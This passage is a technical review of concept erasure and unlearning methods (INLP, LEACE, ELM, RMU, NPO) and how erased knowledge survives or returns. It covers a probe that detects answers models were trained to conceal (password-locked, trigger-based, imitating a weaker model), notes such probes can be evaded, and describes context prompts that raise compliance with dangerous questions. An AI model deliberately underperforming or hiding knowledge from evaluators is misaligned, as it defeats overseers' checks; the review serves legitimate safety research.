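*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). An engineer first trains a linear classifier to separate, say, insulting posts from others, using the model's internal states as it reads them. The classifier scores a state x by w · x, where w is its list of weights, so only the part of x that lies along w affects the score. Deleting that part, just as Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction, gives every post the same score. But a new classifier trained on the edited states may still separate the posts along another direction. The engineer deletes that one too, and repeats the process until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common class.

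Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. They took the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of deletion. A small neural network with one hidden layer still got 85.0%. The gender information had survived in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use but that a language model, which is highly nonlinear, might.

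### Linear guardedness

Internal states linearly guard a concept if no linear classifier can use them to predict the concept with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used. A convex loss is one whose curve never bends downward, such as squared error or the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that internal states linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same average internal state.

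Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average state. Under a convex loss, spreading the scores around that average can't reduce the average loss. So the classifier does no better than if every post had its class's average state. If the class averages are equal, all posts would then have the same state, and the classifier could do no better than a constant guess.

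An example with a single number per post shows how weak this condition is. Put half of class A at −1 and half at +1, put all of class B at 0, and make the classes equally large. Both averages are 0. Now train a linear classifier to output 1 for A and 0 for B, with squared error as the loss. The best constant guess is 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. A classifier with slope a outputs 0.5 + ax, and its average loss is

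0.25 + a²/2

so any slope other than zero makes it worse. The states pass the linear test, yet the absolute value of x is 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B, which separates them perfectly. A neural network can compute it with two neurons, one that passes on x when x is positive and one that passes on −x when x is negative.

Whether a concept counts as guarded also depends on the choice of loss. A cut-off that labels everything above 0.5 as A classifies 75% of these points correctly, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Ravfogel and colleagues defined guardedness by accuracy, which is not a convex loss, so the example fails their definition even though it satisfies the later one.

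### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the class averages equal, including one that replaces every state with zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is the original state and μ is the average state over all posts, so x − μ is how far this post is from the average. W "whitens" that difference by rescaling and rotating the space until the states vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the directions in which the whitened states vary with the concept. A yes-or-no concept, such as whether a post is insulting, has at most one such direction. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

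Ablating the difference between the two class averages would also make them equal, but whitening lets LEACE do this with a smaller change to the states. For example, suppose the states have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1, and insults differ from other posts by the same amount in both. Ablation changes the states by an average squared distance of 50.5. LEACE changes them by only about 2, because it determines how much to subtract almost entirely from the second coordinate, where the difference is larger relative to the variance.

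A small edit can erase a concept with little harm to other abilities. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, as it read short professional biographies. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

However, LEACE changes nothing in the example with −1, 0 and +1, because the averages are already equal. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data arose. This is mildly reassuring for the forum company, since a later layer might still recover a concept that an engineer erased with LEACE at an earlier layer.

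Erasure can also fail against linear classifiers restricted to some of the posts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this for a concept correlated with something the model needs to keep. Suppose that insults on the forum are more common among angry posts than calm ones. An edit that makes insults linearly unreadable across the whole forum must then either destroy the linear signal for anger or leave insults linearly readable among the angry posts, the calm posts or both.

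He and colleagues tested this on models that read chest X-rays. In a set of 19,237 images, 39% of patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, compared with 1% of the others. After LEACE, a probe on the whole set predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, so the erasure looked successful. But among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still detect the tube. Checking an erasure with one probe on all the data can therefore miss much of the information that remains.

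### Was the model using the concept?

Like ablation, erasure can show whether a model uses a concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's final internal states, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their main setting, BERT could see the word it had to output, and it was right about 94% of the time before the erasure.

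Elazar and colleagues used two controls to help rule out simpler explanations. Deleting anything from an internal state may reduce accuracy, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. In the second control, they restored the erased property as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

Removing information about broad part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, lowered BERT's accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT evidently relied on this information. But removing information about where a phrase begins slightly raised accuracy, to 94.2%, although a probe could detect phrase beginnings from the same states with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was not significantly related to how much removing the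 property lowered BERT's accuracy.

INLP is imprecise for this test because it can delete hundreds of directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with more precise erasure.

| Property removed | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
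| Grammatical role in the sentence | 8.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

BERT used all three properties, since LEACE hurt performance more than random deletion in each case. But most of the damage from INLP came from losing other information. For grammatical role, deleting the same number of directions at random lowered accuracy even more than INLP did, to 4.7%.

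The effect is larger if the erasure covers the whole network. Belrose and colleagues used a method they call concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer in turn, to erase information about parts of speech from several language models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model went from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while random erasure made no difference. The largest Pythia model they tested did worse than a baseline that uses only word frequencies. Parts of speech matter to almost every sentence, so erasing a narrower concept such as insults would presumably harm prediction much less. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on narrower concepts.

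The useful version of this experiment for moderation would erase the insult direction and then measure the model's hits and false alarms on real posts. If the model lost much of its sensitivity, and far more than after erasing random directions, that would show that moderation depends on the erased information.

### Erasing what the model can classify

LEACE needs labeled examples and acts on internal states. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht et al., 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which instead retrains the weights. Its training signal comes from the model's own ability to recognize which texts show knowledge of a topic.

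The model never has to answer a question about this. Gandikota and colleagues put one of two prefixes in front of a text, saying roughly that its writer is an expert on the topic or a novice. If the text is much more probable after the expert prefix, the model has in effect classified it as an expert's. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the text favors one class over the other, whatever the starting odds. The same works for each next word, and gives the distribution that the erased model should learn:

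new P(word) ∝ P(word) × [ P(word | novice) / P(word | expert) ]^η

Each probability also depends on the text so far, ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the topic is Harry Potter, the next word is the name of Harry's owl, and only two answers are possible. The model normally gives "Hedwig" a probability of 80% and "Snowy" 20%. With the expert prefix it gives 90% and 10%, and with the novice prefix 30% and 70%. At η = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of "Hedwig" by 1/3 and that of "Snowy" by 7, so "Hedwig" falls to 16% after rescaling. Gandikota and colleagues used η = 500, which reduces the probability of any word that an expert would favor almost to zero.

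Training then combines up to three losses. The first pulls the model's predictions on texts about the topic toward this new distribution, which is computed using a frozen copy of the original model. The second keeps its predictions on other texts as they were. The third trains the model on fluent replacement text that the frozen copy generates using the same formula. This third loss was necessary only for the smaller models. The weight changes are small additions to a few early layers.

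The main tests used WMDP, a set of four-option questions on hazardous biology and computer security, where guessing gives 25%. The table measures fluency by a different language model's perplexity on what the erased model wrote when asked about the topic, so lower is better.

| Before → after ELM | Biology | Security | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% | 6.0 → 10.9 |
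| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% → 33.1% | 61.8% → 27.1% | 80.8% → 78.4% | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4% → 33.7% | 54.8% → 28.2% | 77.7% → 75.2% | 2.8 → 4.8 |

Erasure lowered general-knowledge scores by about two points. Scores on harmless MMLU subjects close to the erased ones fell somewhat more, which Gandikota and colleagues list as a limitation. When training left out the loss term that protects other texts, Zephyr's MMLU score dropped to 23.6%, no better than guessing. The text about erased topics was fluent but often senseless. For example, when asked about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, the erased Zephyr started writing about the release of a video game.

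ELM comes close to removal as this report defines it. An automated search of more than 5,000 steps found no prompt that brought the hazardous content back, and linear probes for the answers to the test questions scored near chance at every layer. Retraining on the erased texts raised the biology score only from 29.7% to 42.2%.

There are signs that ELM models keep some ability to recognize a topic after losing the ability to answer questions about it. When asked about vaccines and virus genomes, the erased Zephyr model replied that the subject "sounds too dangerous to pursue". Its training had included replies that call the concept harmful and change the subject, and a model has to detect a topic before it can avoid it. Part of the network also still reacted to texts about the erased topics, since the size of its internal states in the early layers was unusual on them. But Gandikota and colleagues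 did not test whether the model could tell hazardous texts from harmless ones, so its sensitivity and criterion are unknown. A company that wants a detector could keep the original model, which already does the classifying during training.

### Choosing the right answer and writing it

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, compared recognition with production more directly. They erased 18 concepts, one at a time, from two chat models and asked each question both as multiple choice with four options and as an open question, where the model had to write the answer itself. They tuned every erasure method on the multiple-choice questions.

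EMBER, the paper's own method, edits the vectors that represent a concept's words at the network's input. The other three methods act on the MLP layers: SNMF deletes directions related to the concept, CRISP trains the model to suppress features that respond to it, and RMU scrambles the internal states. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show how much of the original ability remains, after subtracting from the multiple-choice scores the 25% that guessing would give.

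| | Multiple choice | Open | Kept, multiple choice | Kept, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4% | 67.1% | 100% | 100% |
| SNMF | 43.8% | 10.7% | 32% | 16% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 4.8% | 20% | 7% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 4.2% | 0% | 6% |
| EMBER alone | 45.8% | 35.8% | 35% | 53% |

In the raw scores, recognition appears to survive erasure much better than production, but guessing accounts for much of the gap. After correcting for guessing, SNMF and CRISP still leave more recognition than production, while EMBER alone leaves less. On Gemma-2-2B, the other chat model, all three MLP methods left more recognition than production. Whether erasure spares recognition therefore depends on both the method and the model.

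CRISP also lowered Llama's scores on topics related to the erased one, such as other fantasy novels when the erased topic was Harry Potter. The model's open-form score on these topics fell from 79.3% to 43.4%, and its multiple-choice score fell from 92.4% to 76.6%. A moderation model with the concept of insults erased might likewise become worse at explaining threats or sarcasm. But the forum company needs something closer to noticing that a passage is about Harry Potter, which is easier than picking the right fact about the series.

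### Image generators

Companies also erase concepts from image generators, such as an artist's style or a real person's face. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance from destruction. In avoidance, the prompt no longer produces the concept but the model can still generate it, while in destruction the model loses that ability. This is close to the distinction between suppression and removal.

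They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. When a prompt named the erased concept, a classifier found it in at most 4.4% of the images. Then they had the original model run the first 5 of 50 steps and the erased model run the rest. After one method, UCE, the concept reappeared in 42.7% of the finished images. After gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, it reappeared in 1.1%. But gradient ascent did more harm to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognized in 52.2% of its images, against 75.0% for UCE.

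This is the closest the image studies come to testing whether a model can recognize a concept in its input. A model that completes a half-formed church after the concept has been erased has picked up something churchlike from the image, though it may only be extending shapes and textures.

The wording of a prompt can also supply context that evokes an erased concept. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a model that has lost "horse" may still draw one when asked for a jockey at a racetrack. Because the concepts overlap inside the model, an edit has to either leave some of the target reachable or damage related concepts. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of five erasure methods, found both problems. According to *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), later fine-tuning may also restore an erased concept.

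Erasure also leaves a record of its target in the weights. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACER, a tool that identifies the concepts a developer has erased and does so without generating images. It subtracts the original weights from the edited ones, then runs a long list of candidate words through the model and looks for the word whose internal representation best matches the directions in which the weights changed. It sets aside the part of the change that this word explains and searches for the next word. It stops when the best remaining candidate no longer stands out from the rest, and the number of words found by then gives the number of erased concepts.

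On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER identified the exact set of erased concepts in at least 98% of cases on average for each of 12 erasure methods, with up to 20 concepts erased at once. In a separate test, five concepts were erased and every tool was given that number in advance. TRACER found all five, while comparing images from before and after the erasure found between 16% and 52% of them, depending on the method.

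TRACER works by comparing a generator's weights before and after erasure, so its success doesn't show that the erased generator can itself recognize the missing concept. But if a developer erases a list of private individuals from a public model and releases the result, anyone with both versions may be able to recover the list.

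## Unlearning: what is lost along with the target

Unlearning needs a forget set and a retain set, whereas concept erasure usually needs labeled examples. For dangerous biology, the forget set might be research papers on viruses and the retain set a sample of Wikipedia. Most studies compare new methods with two older ones, RMU and NPO. RMU scrambles the model's internal states, and NPO makes the model less likely to write the forget-set text. The forum company would care most about what these methods do while the model reads forget-set text, since reading insults is a moderator's main task.

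### Scrambling the internal states

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. RMU picks one layer of the model and minimizes

L = E_forget ‖h − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the internal state at that layer in the model under training, and h₀ is the state of a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The double bars stand for distance, and each E is an average over all the tokens in one of the two sets. The engineer draws the direction u at random once and keeps it fixed, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The first term therefore pulls the model's states on dangerous text toward a single meaningless point. The second term keeps its states on other text close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of this term. Barez, Fu and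 colleagues describe a version that does this after the eighth layer, so every later layer receives the scrambled states.

If RMU training brought this loss to zero, every token of dangerous text in the forget set would have exactly the same state, c·u, and the later layers could not tell one virus from another. They could still perfectly distinguish dangerous text from ordinary text, as long as no ordinary text had that state too. RMU would therefore sharpen the distinction between the forget set and the retain set. Jain and colleagues saw a milder effect after safety training, where the states for unsafe inputs spread out mainly along one direction.

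Real training stops well short of zero, but there is some evidence that RMU works this way in practice. Barez, Fu and colleagues cite an analysis in which Andy Arditi, the lead author of the refusal study, traces much of RMU's effect to noise that enters the residual stream when the model detects a hazardous context, and less of it to loss of the knowledge itself. A model like this must still recognize a hazardous topic for the noise to disrupt its answers.

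If the forum company used RMU on insults, a probe at the scrambled layer might therefore still separate insults from other posts very well. But the model itself might produce nonsense when asked to classify an insult, because its later layers never learned what the point c·u means.

### Lowering the probability of the text

The simplest way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backward so that the model becomes worse at predicting it. Nothing tells this process when to stop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model soon collapses and writes gibberish on every subject. Their alternative, NPO, is the DPO loss without the preferred continuation:

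L = (2/β) E_forget [ log(1 + N^β) ]

As in DPO, N is the forget-set text's current probability divided by its original one, and β is a constant. The loss falls toward zero as N does, but it can't go below zero. Each training step on a text equals the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

2N^β / (1 + N^β)

This weight is 1 at the start, when N is 1. With β at 1, it drops to 0.2 once the text is a ninth as likely as at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a ninety-ninth as likely. Training therefore mostly stops lowering a text's probability once the model has become much less likely to write it. If β is close to zero, the weight hardly changes and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

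Zhang and colleagues taught a model biographies of 200 invented authors, then tested NPO by using it to remove some of them. Earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth of the biographies without ruining the model. NPO, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, gave reasonable results when removing half.

Like DPO, NPO measures only what the model is likely to write. Experiments would have to test whether a model can satisfy the NPO objective by never producing a forgotten fact while still being able to pick it out of a list, much as GPT-2 kept its toxic vectors after DPO.

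### Telling a hidden answer from a missing one

A model can give the same wrong reply whether it is hiding the answer or never had it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) distinguishes these cases by adapting the Concealed Information Test from police work. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto's version, the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), looks for a stronger response inside the model.

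PIR starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when nothing encourages it to hide anything. For each question, it records the residual stream at the last token of every option, then subtracts the average state of the wrong options from the state of the right one. The average of these differences over all the questions is the recognition direction, w. On a new question, PIR scores each option by

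score = (state at the option's last token) · w

and takes the highest-scoring option as the one that the model recognizes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On questions that the models did not know, PIR was right 28–40% of the time, so Dingeto uses this somewhat higher level as the baseline.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to answer against what they knew. The models gave wrong answers, but PIR still found the right one in 70–87% of cases. Dingeto then tested models that had gone through unlearning and models that had been trained in other ways to withhold answers. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B.

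| | Right answer recognized | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to answer correctly only after a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Trained with circuit-breaking | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Before RMU | 0.85 | |
| After RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Circuit-breaking disrupts the internal states that lead to unwanted output, and can make a model seem to have forgotten something. PIR shows that the model still has the answer. Imitating a weaker model hid the answers best, but PIR still scored well above the baseline. After RMU, by contrast, PIR scored little better than on questions whose answers the model had never known.

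The recognition direction also affects what the model does. When Dingeto added it to the internal states at a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. But PIR can fail if someone trains a model specifically to evade it.

The fall after RMU may not mean that the model lost the facts. RMU trains the model to have the same state on all dangerous text, and options with the same state get the same score. PIR would then do no better than guessing, even if the weights of earlier layers still held the facts. Dingeto acknowledges that PIR reads only intact internal states and so can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that a model never had.

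NPO's results are more informative than RMU's because NPO has no term that scrambles internal states. In Qwen2.5-7B, recognition of biology answers fell from 0.85 to 0.38 after NPO and to 0.36 after RMU, against a baseline of 0.35. Lowering the probability a model gives to a text can therefore also remove its ability to recognize the facts in that text. In Zephyr-7B, the loss after NPO was only partial, from 0.91 to 0.51. Other researchers had trained these models, and the unlearning had also damaged abilities outside its target, so part of the fall may reflect general damage.

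Dingeto also used RMU to unlearn computer security alone. Recognition in that field fell to 0.34, below its baseline of 0.42. In biology it fell from 0.91 to 0.68, and in chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51. Dingeto takes this as a sign that unlearning mainly affected the targeted field, which is fair, but the other two fields also lost a good deal. After subtracting the 0.25 expected from guessing, biology kept about 65% of its original recognition and chemistry about half. These results come from a single training run.

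By the definitions used here, RMU and NPO can thus come close to removal, although further training often brings some unlearned knowledge back.

PIR, like the Harry Potter questions, tests whether a model can pick out the right fact, while a safety filter mainly has to recognize what the user wants. A model may be unable to identify which of four proteins makes a virus more contagious and still recognize that a user is asking how to make one more contagious. The analysis of RMU's noise suggests that a model can keep that ability, as does the ELM model that lost its virology knowledge but still called the subject too dangerous. A direct test would give a model dangerous and harmless requests on the same subject before and after unlearning. The closest experiment to this comes from research on how to keep unlearning from damaging harmless expertise.

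### Knowledge holes

Researchers usually check for collateral damage with a general test such as MMLU, and unlearned models usually pass. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for losses that such tests miss. They count a prompt as revealing a knowledge hole if it is a valid, well-formed question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and if the forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it. The last condition keeps intended forgetting from counting as damage.

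They searched for holes in two ways. To test knowledge close to the forget set, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forgotten texts. If a text explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. To test knowledge further from the forget set, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer as badly as possible. A language model graded all the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant gibberish or an unfinished reply.

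| Method | Keyword questions scoring 1 | Searched questions scoring 1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on the retain set | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| Gradient ascent, with random answers as replacements | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| NPO with retain-set training | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The original models scored 1 on none of the keyword questions and on at most 1% of the searched ones. The searched questions are a collection of known failures, so 98.7% says nothing about how often RMU fails on ordinary questions. The keyword questions are a fairer sample of what lies near the forget set, and there the RMU model failed on nearly half while its MMLU score fell by about one point. (RMU had a different base model and forget set from the other three methods, so its row is not directly comparable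 with theirs.)

The RMU model could not coherently answer a question about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. The RMU loss helps explain this. It pushes the model's activations on the forget set toward one point and holds those on the retain set in place, but it doesn't constrain activations on text in neither set. Harmless virology looks much more like the forget set than like a typical Wikipedia article. If RMU works by detecting a topic and adding noise, failures like this are the detector's false positives. A forum model with the same problem might become incoherent when given a post that quotes an insult to complain about it.

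The damage from unlearning is hard to repair. Ko and colleagues took a model that had unlearned by gradient ascent with random answers and retrained it on the questions it had failed. Its answers improved, but it also gave harmful answers again to 10% or 90% of the harmful prompts, depending on the type of retraining. They then tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. Each new search still found new questions that the model failed, and over three rounds the share of keyword questions scoring 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%.

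### How far the damage spreads

There is a mathematical reason to expect damage near the forget set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyzed gradient ascent in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They compared a model that unlearns one example, f, with a model retrained without it. On any other example q, the unlearned model's extra error is roughly proportional to

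(q · f)²

If all examples have length 1, unlearning does nine times as much damage to an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one as to an example with a similarity of 0.3. Similarly, after a network that classifies handwritten digits unlearned the nines, it lost the most accuracy on the digits it represented most like nines.

Dolgova and Stich also studied whether a retain set can repair this damage, using a related model that learns random labels for the forgotten examples. Training on the retain set can repair the model's predictions on the retained examples, but some of the damage remains on new examples that overlap with the forgotten ones. This fits the results of Ko and colleagues and suggests that a retain set mainly protects the examples it contains.

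In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the effects of unlearning spread in language models. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They used three methods to unlearn each set separately in two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then measured how much perplexity rose on the forget set, on other passages from the same area, and on passages from different areas.

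For every combination of model and method, the average damage was largest on the forget set, smaller in the same area and smallest, but still present, in other areas. Gradient ascent raised Llama's perplexity 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold in the same area and 2.4-fold in other areas. NPO raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%, as did UNDIAL, a gentler method that trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions.

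Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge, so Su and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about the passages to test the Llama models that had gone through gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 points on other passages in the same area and 2.9 points on passages in other areas. By this measure, unlearning affected related subjects only slightly more than unrelated ones, and both much less than the forget set.

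They then asked whether an engineer could predict the damage before doing any unlearning. They defined it as

leakage = log(rise in perplexity on the other text) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

which is 0 if the other text is unharmed and 1 if it suffers as much as the forget set. In the gradient-ascent example, the average rises would give a leakage of 0.81 in the same area and 0.54 in the others. A simple statistical model then tried to predict leakage from 80 features of the two texts, such as their length, their vocabulary and the distance between their average positions in a space of meanings. Distance was the best single predictor, and more distant texts suffered less.

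The predictions can rank forget sets by risk, but how accurately is unclear. On subject areas that the statistical model had not trained on, Su and colleagues report a rank correlation between predicted and actual leakage of 0.93 for gradient ascent and as low as 0.51 for NPO. But in a separate comparison on Llama, which should be the same kind of test, the correlation for gradient ascent is only 0.54. They did not test RMU, which may cause a different pattern of damage because it acts on internal states.

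Distance in meaning is also an incomplete guide to the risk, because a model stores more things than it has dimensions and unrelated things can share directions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, showed that someone could exploit this to damage a model's knowledge of a target, such as a rival's brand, by asking a company to remove harmless entries that overlap with it. The company would check that the named entries were gone and not notice the other damage.

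For a moderation model, the texts closest to a forget set of insults would include threats, sarcasm, friendly teasing and complaints about being insulted. A moderator has to tell insults apart from these, so unlearning would do the most damage on the texts the model most needs to classify correctly.

### Sparing harmless expertise

If unlearning does damage through directions that other knowledge shares with the target, an engineer can try to keep the edit out of those directions. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) takes this approach for fields where harmless and dangerous work use the same vocabulary, such as computer security.

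The method first runs harmless questions from the field through the model and records the states h that enter a given weight matrix W. It finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these states and collects them as the columns of a matrix V. It then allows only edits of the form

W' = W + ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

where I leaves a state unchanged. The factor in brackets is ablation again, used here as protection: it deletes the part of a state that lies along the harmless directions before the edit ΔW can act on it. For a state that lies entirely along them, W' gives the same result as W. In the last quarter of the layers, where Ronchetti made the edits, the harmless directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which leaves plenty of room.

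The main version learns ΔW by gradient ascent on passages about hacking. Ronchetti tested it on 519 pairs of questions, one dangerous and one harmless from the same field, and on the WMDP questions about computer security.

| Before → after | Dangerous questions refused | WMDP, security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.5% → 96.2% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 69.4% → 76.7% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
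| Granite-4.2-3B | 22.0% → 33.1% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.2% → 0.4% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Of the tests here, the paired questions come closest to measuring whether a model recognizes danger, if a refusal counts as judging a question dangerous. The share of dangerous questions refused rose in three of the four models, while the share of harmless questions refused never exceeded 0.4%. These three models evidently still distinguished dangerous questions from harmless ones on the same subject.

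That doesn't mean they became better at it. Training made technical answers about hacking less likely, and Ronchetti suggests that the models then more often gave refusals they were already inclined to give. SmolLM3 almost never refused before training, and its refusals did not increase. In signal detection terms, Ronchetti's explanation describes a criterion shift. A shift toward refusing should also produce more false alarms, but a small increase from zero can easily go unseen in 519 questions. No one asked the models whether a question was dangerous, so SmolLM3 may have recognized the danger every time and answered anyway.

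The refusals also depended on context. When Ronchetti put a harmless question from the same field, with its answer, before a dangerous one, the original Qwen model's compliance with the dangerous questions rose from 17.9% to 37.4%, and the edited model's rose from 1.5% to 15.8%. A model given an ordinary edit, without the protective factor, resisted this almost completely. Ronchetti attributes this to the edit also disrupting how the model processed the harmless example.

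The method worked poorly as unlearning. Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM3 could still pick out the right answers about hacking nearly as often as before, so the method mostly suppressed what they wrote. Granite lost hazardous knowledge, but its general knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by twice as many points. Granite still answered 99.8% of the harmless questions after the edit, but Ronchetti counted any reply other than a refusal as a success, so this figure doesn't measure whether the answers were right. The drop in MMLU suggests that many may have been wrong.

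### Can dangerous and protective knowledge be separated?

Some researchers doubt that any method could remove a dangerous ability and leave the protective one intact, partly because attack and defense rest on the same facts. A security engineer repairing a flaw in a program has to understand how an attacker would use it, and a doctor treating poisoning has to know what the poison does. Unlearning these facts would weaken both attack and defense. Li, Pan and colleagues concede that it may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity.

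The other part of the case concerns reasoning. If two harmless facts together imply a dangerous one, deleting only the dangerous fact achieves little, because a capable model can work it out again. Deleting one of the harmless facts removes useful knowledge, and weakening the model's reasoning does far more damage. An engineer could also train the model to reason normally except about this one inference, but that exception would probably be shallow, and someone would find a way around it. Barez, Fu and colleagues make a similar argument about chemistry, where a model that has lost one route to a substance may find another from what it still knows. This objection becomes more serious as models get better at reasoning.

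The first point implies the blind spot that Barez, Fu and colleagues warn about, where a model fails to recognize attacks. The second implies that unlearning may create this blind spot and still fail to remove the danger.

Defenders of unlearning reply that the overlap is only partial. Li, Pan and colleagues sort biology knowledge by how hazardous it is, aim to keep the general level, and target specialist topics such as rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence. Their questions mainly cover offensive knowledge and avoid protective material such as biosafety procedures. Later methods have improved the trade-off somewhat. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) restricts its edits in a similar way to Ronchetti, and reports lower scores on the hazardous questions and higher scores on MMLU than RMU and NPO. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025)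 attributes much of RMU's difficulty with overlapping knowledge to its disturbing all features alike, and proposes a more selective version.

This reply is most convincing when the unlearned knowledge is far from the knowledge to be kept, and much less so when both belong to the same field. Dingeto's model lost computer security and kept most of its biology, and many models have lost specialist virology while still passing general tests. But the main evidence for most of these methods is a good MMLU score, and Ko and colleagues found good scores in models that could not answer harmless questions about the subject they had unlearned. In Ronchetti's experiments, hazardous knowledge never fell substantially without general knowledge falling too.

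How much unlearning impairs a detector depends on what it has to detect. To recognize a request for help with a nerve agent, a model needs to know what a nerve agent is, but hardly any of the chemistry, so unlearning the chemistry might do little harm to this kind of screening. But finding a hidden flaw in a thousand lines of code takes the same knowledge as exploiting it. Insults seem closer to the code example. Crude ones are easy to spot from their vocabulary, but recognizing that a polite remark is meant to humiliate someone takes much the same understanding as writing it.

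For cases where separation fails, Li, Pan and colleagues suggest offering the public an unlearned model and giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, the unrestricted original. The forum company could keep the original as its detector, as it could with ELM. Someone has to keep the original secure, and a developer who filters the training data from the start won't have an unrestricted model unless it trains a second one.

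## Filtering the training data: models that never met the behavior

Unlike unlearning, filtering happens before the model learns the material, so there is little to suppress or remove later. If a model learns both to write insults and to recognize them by reading examples, filtering out those examples should make it worse at both, and the first large study of the question found that it did.

### Toxic text

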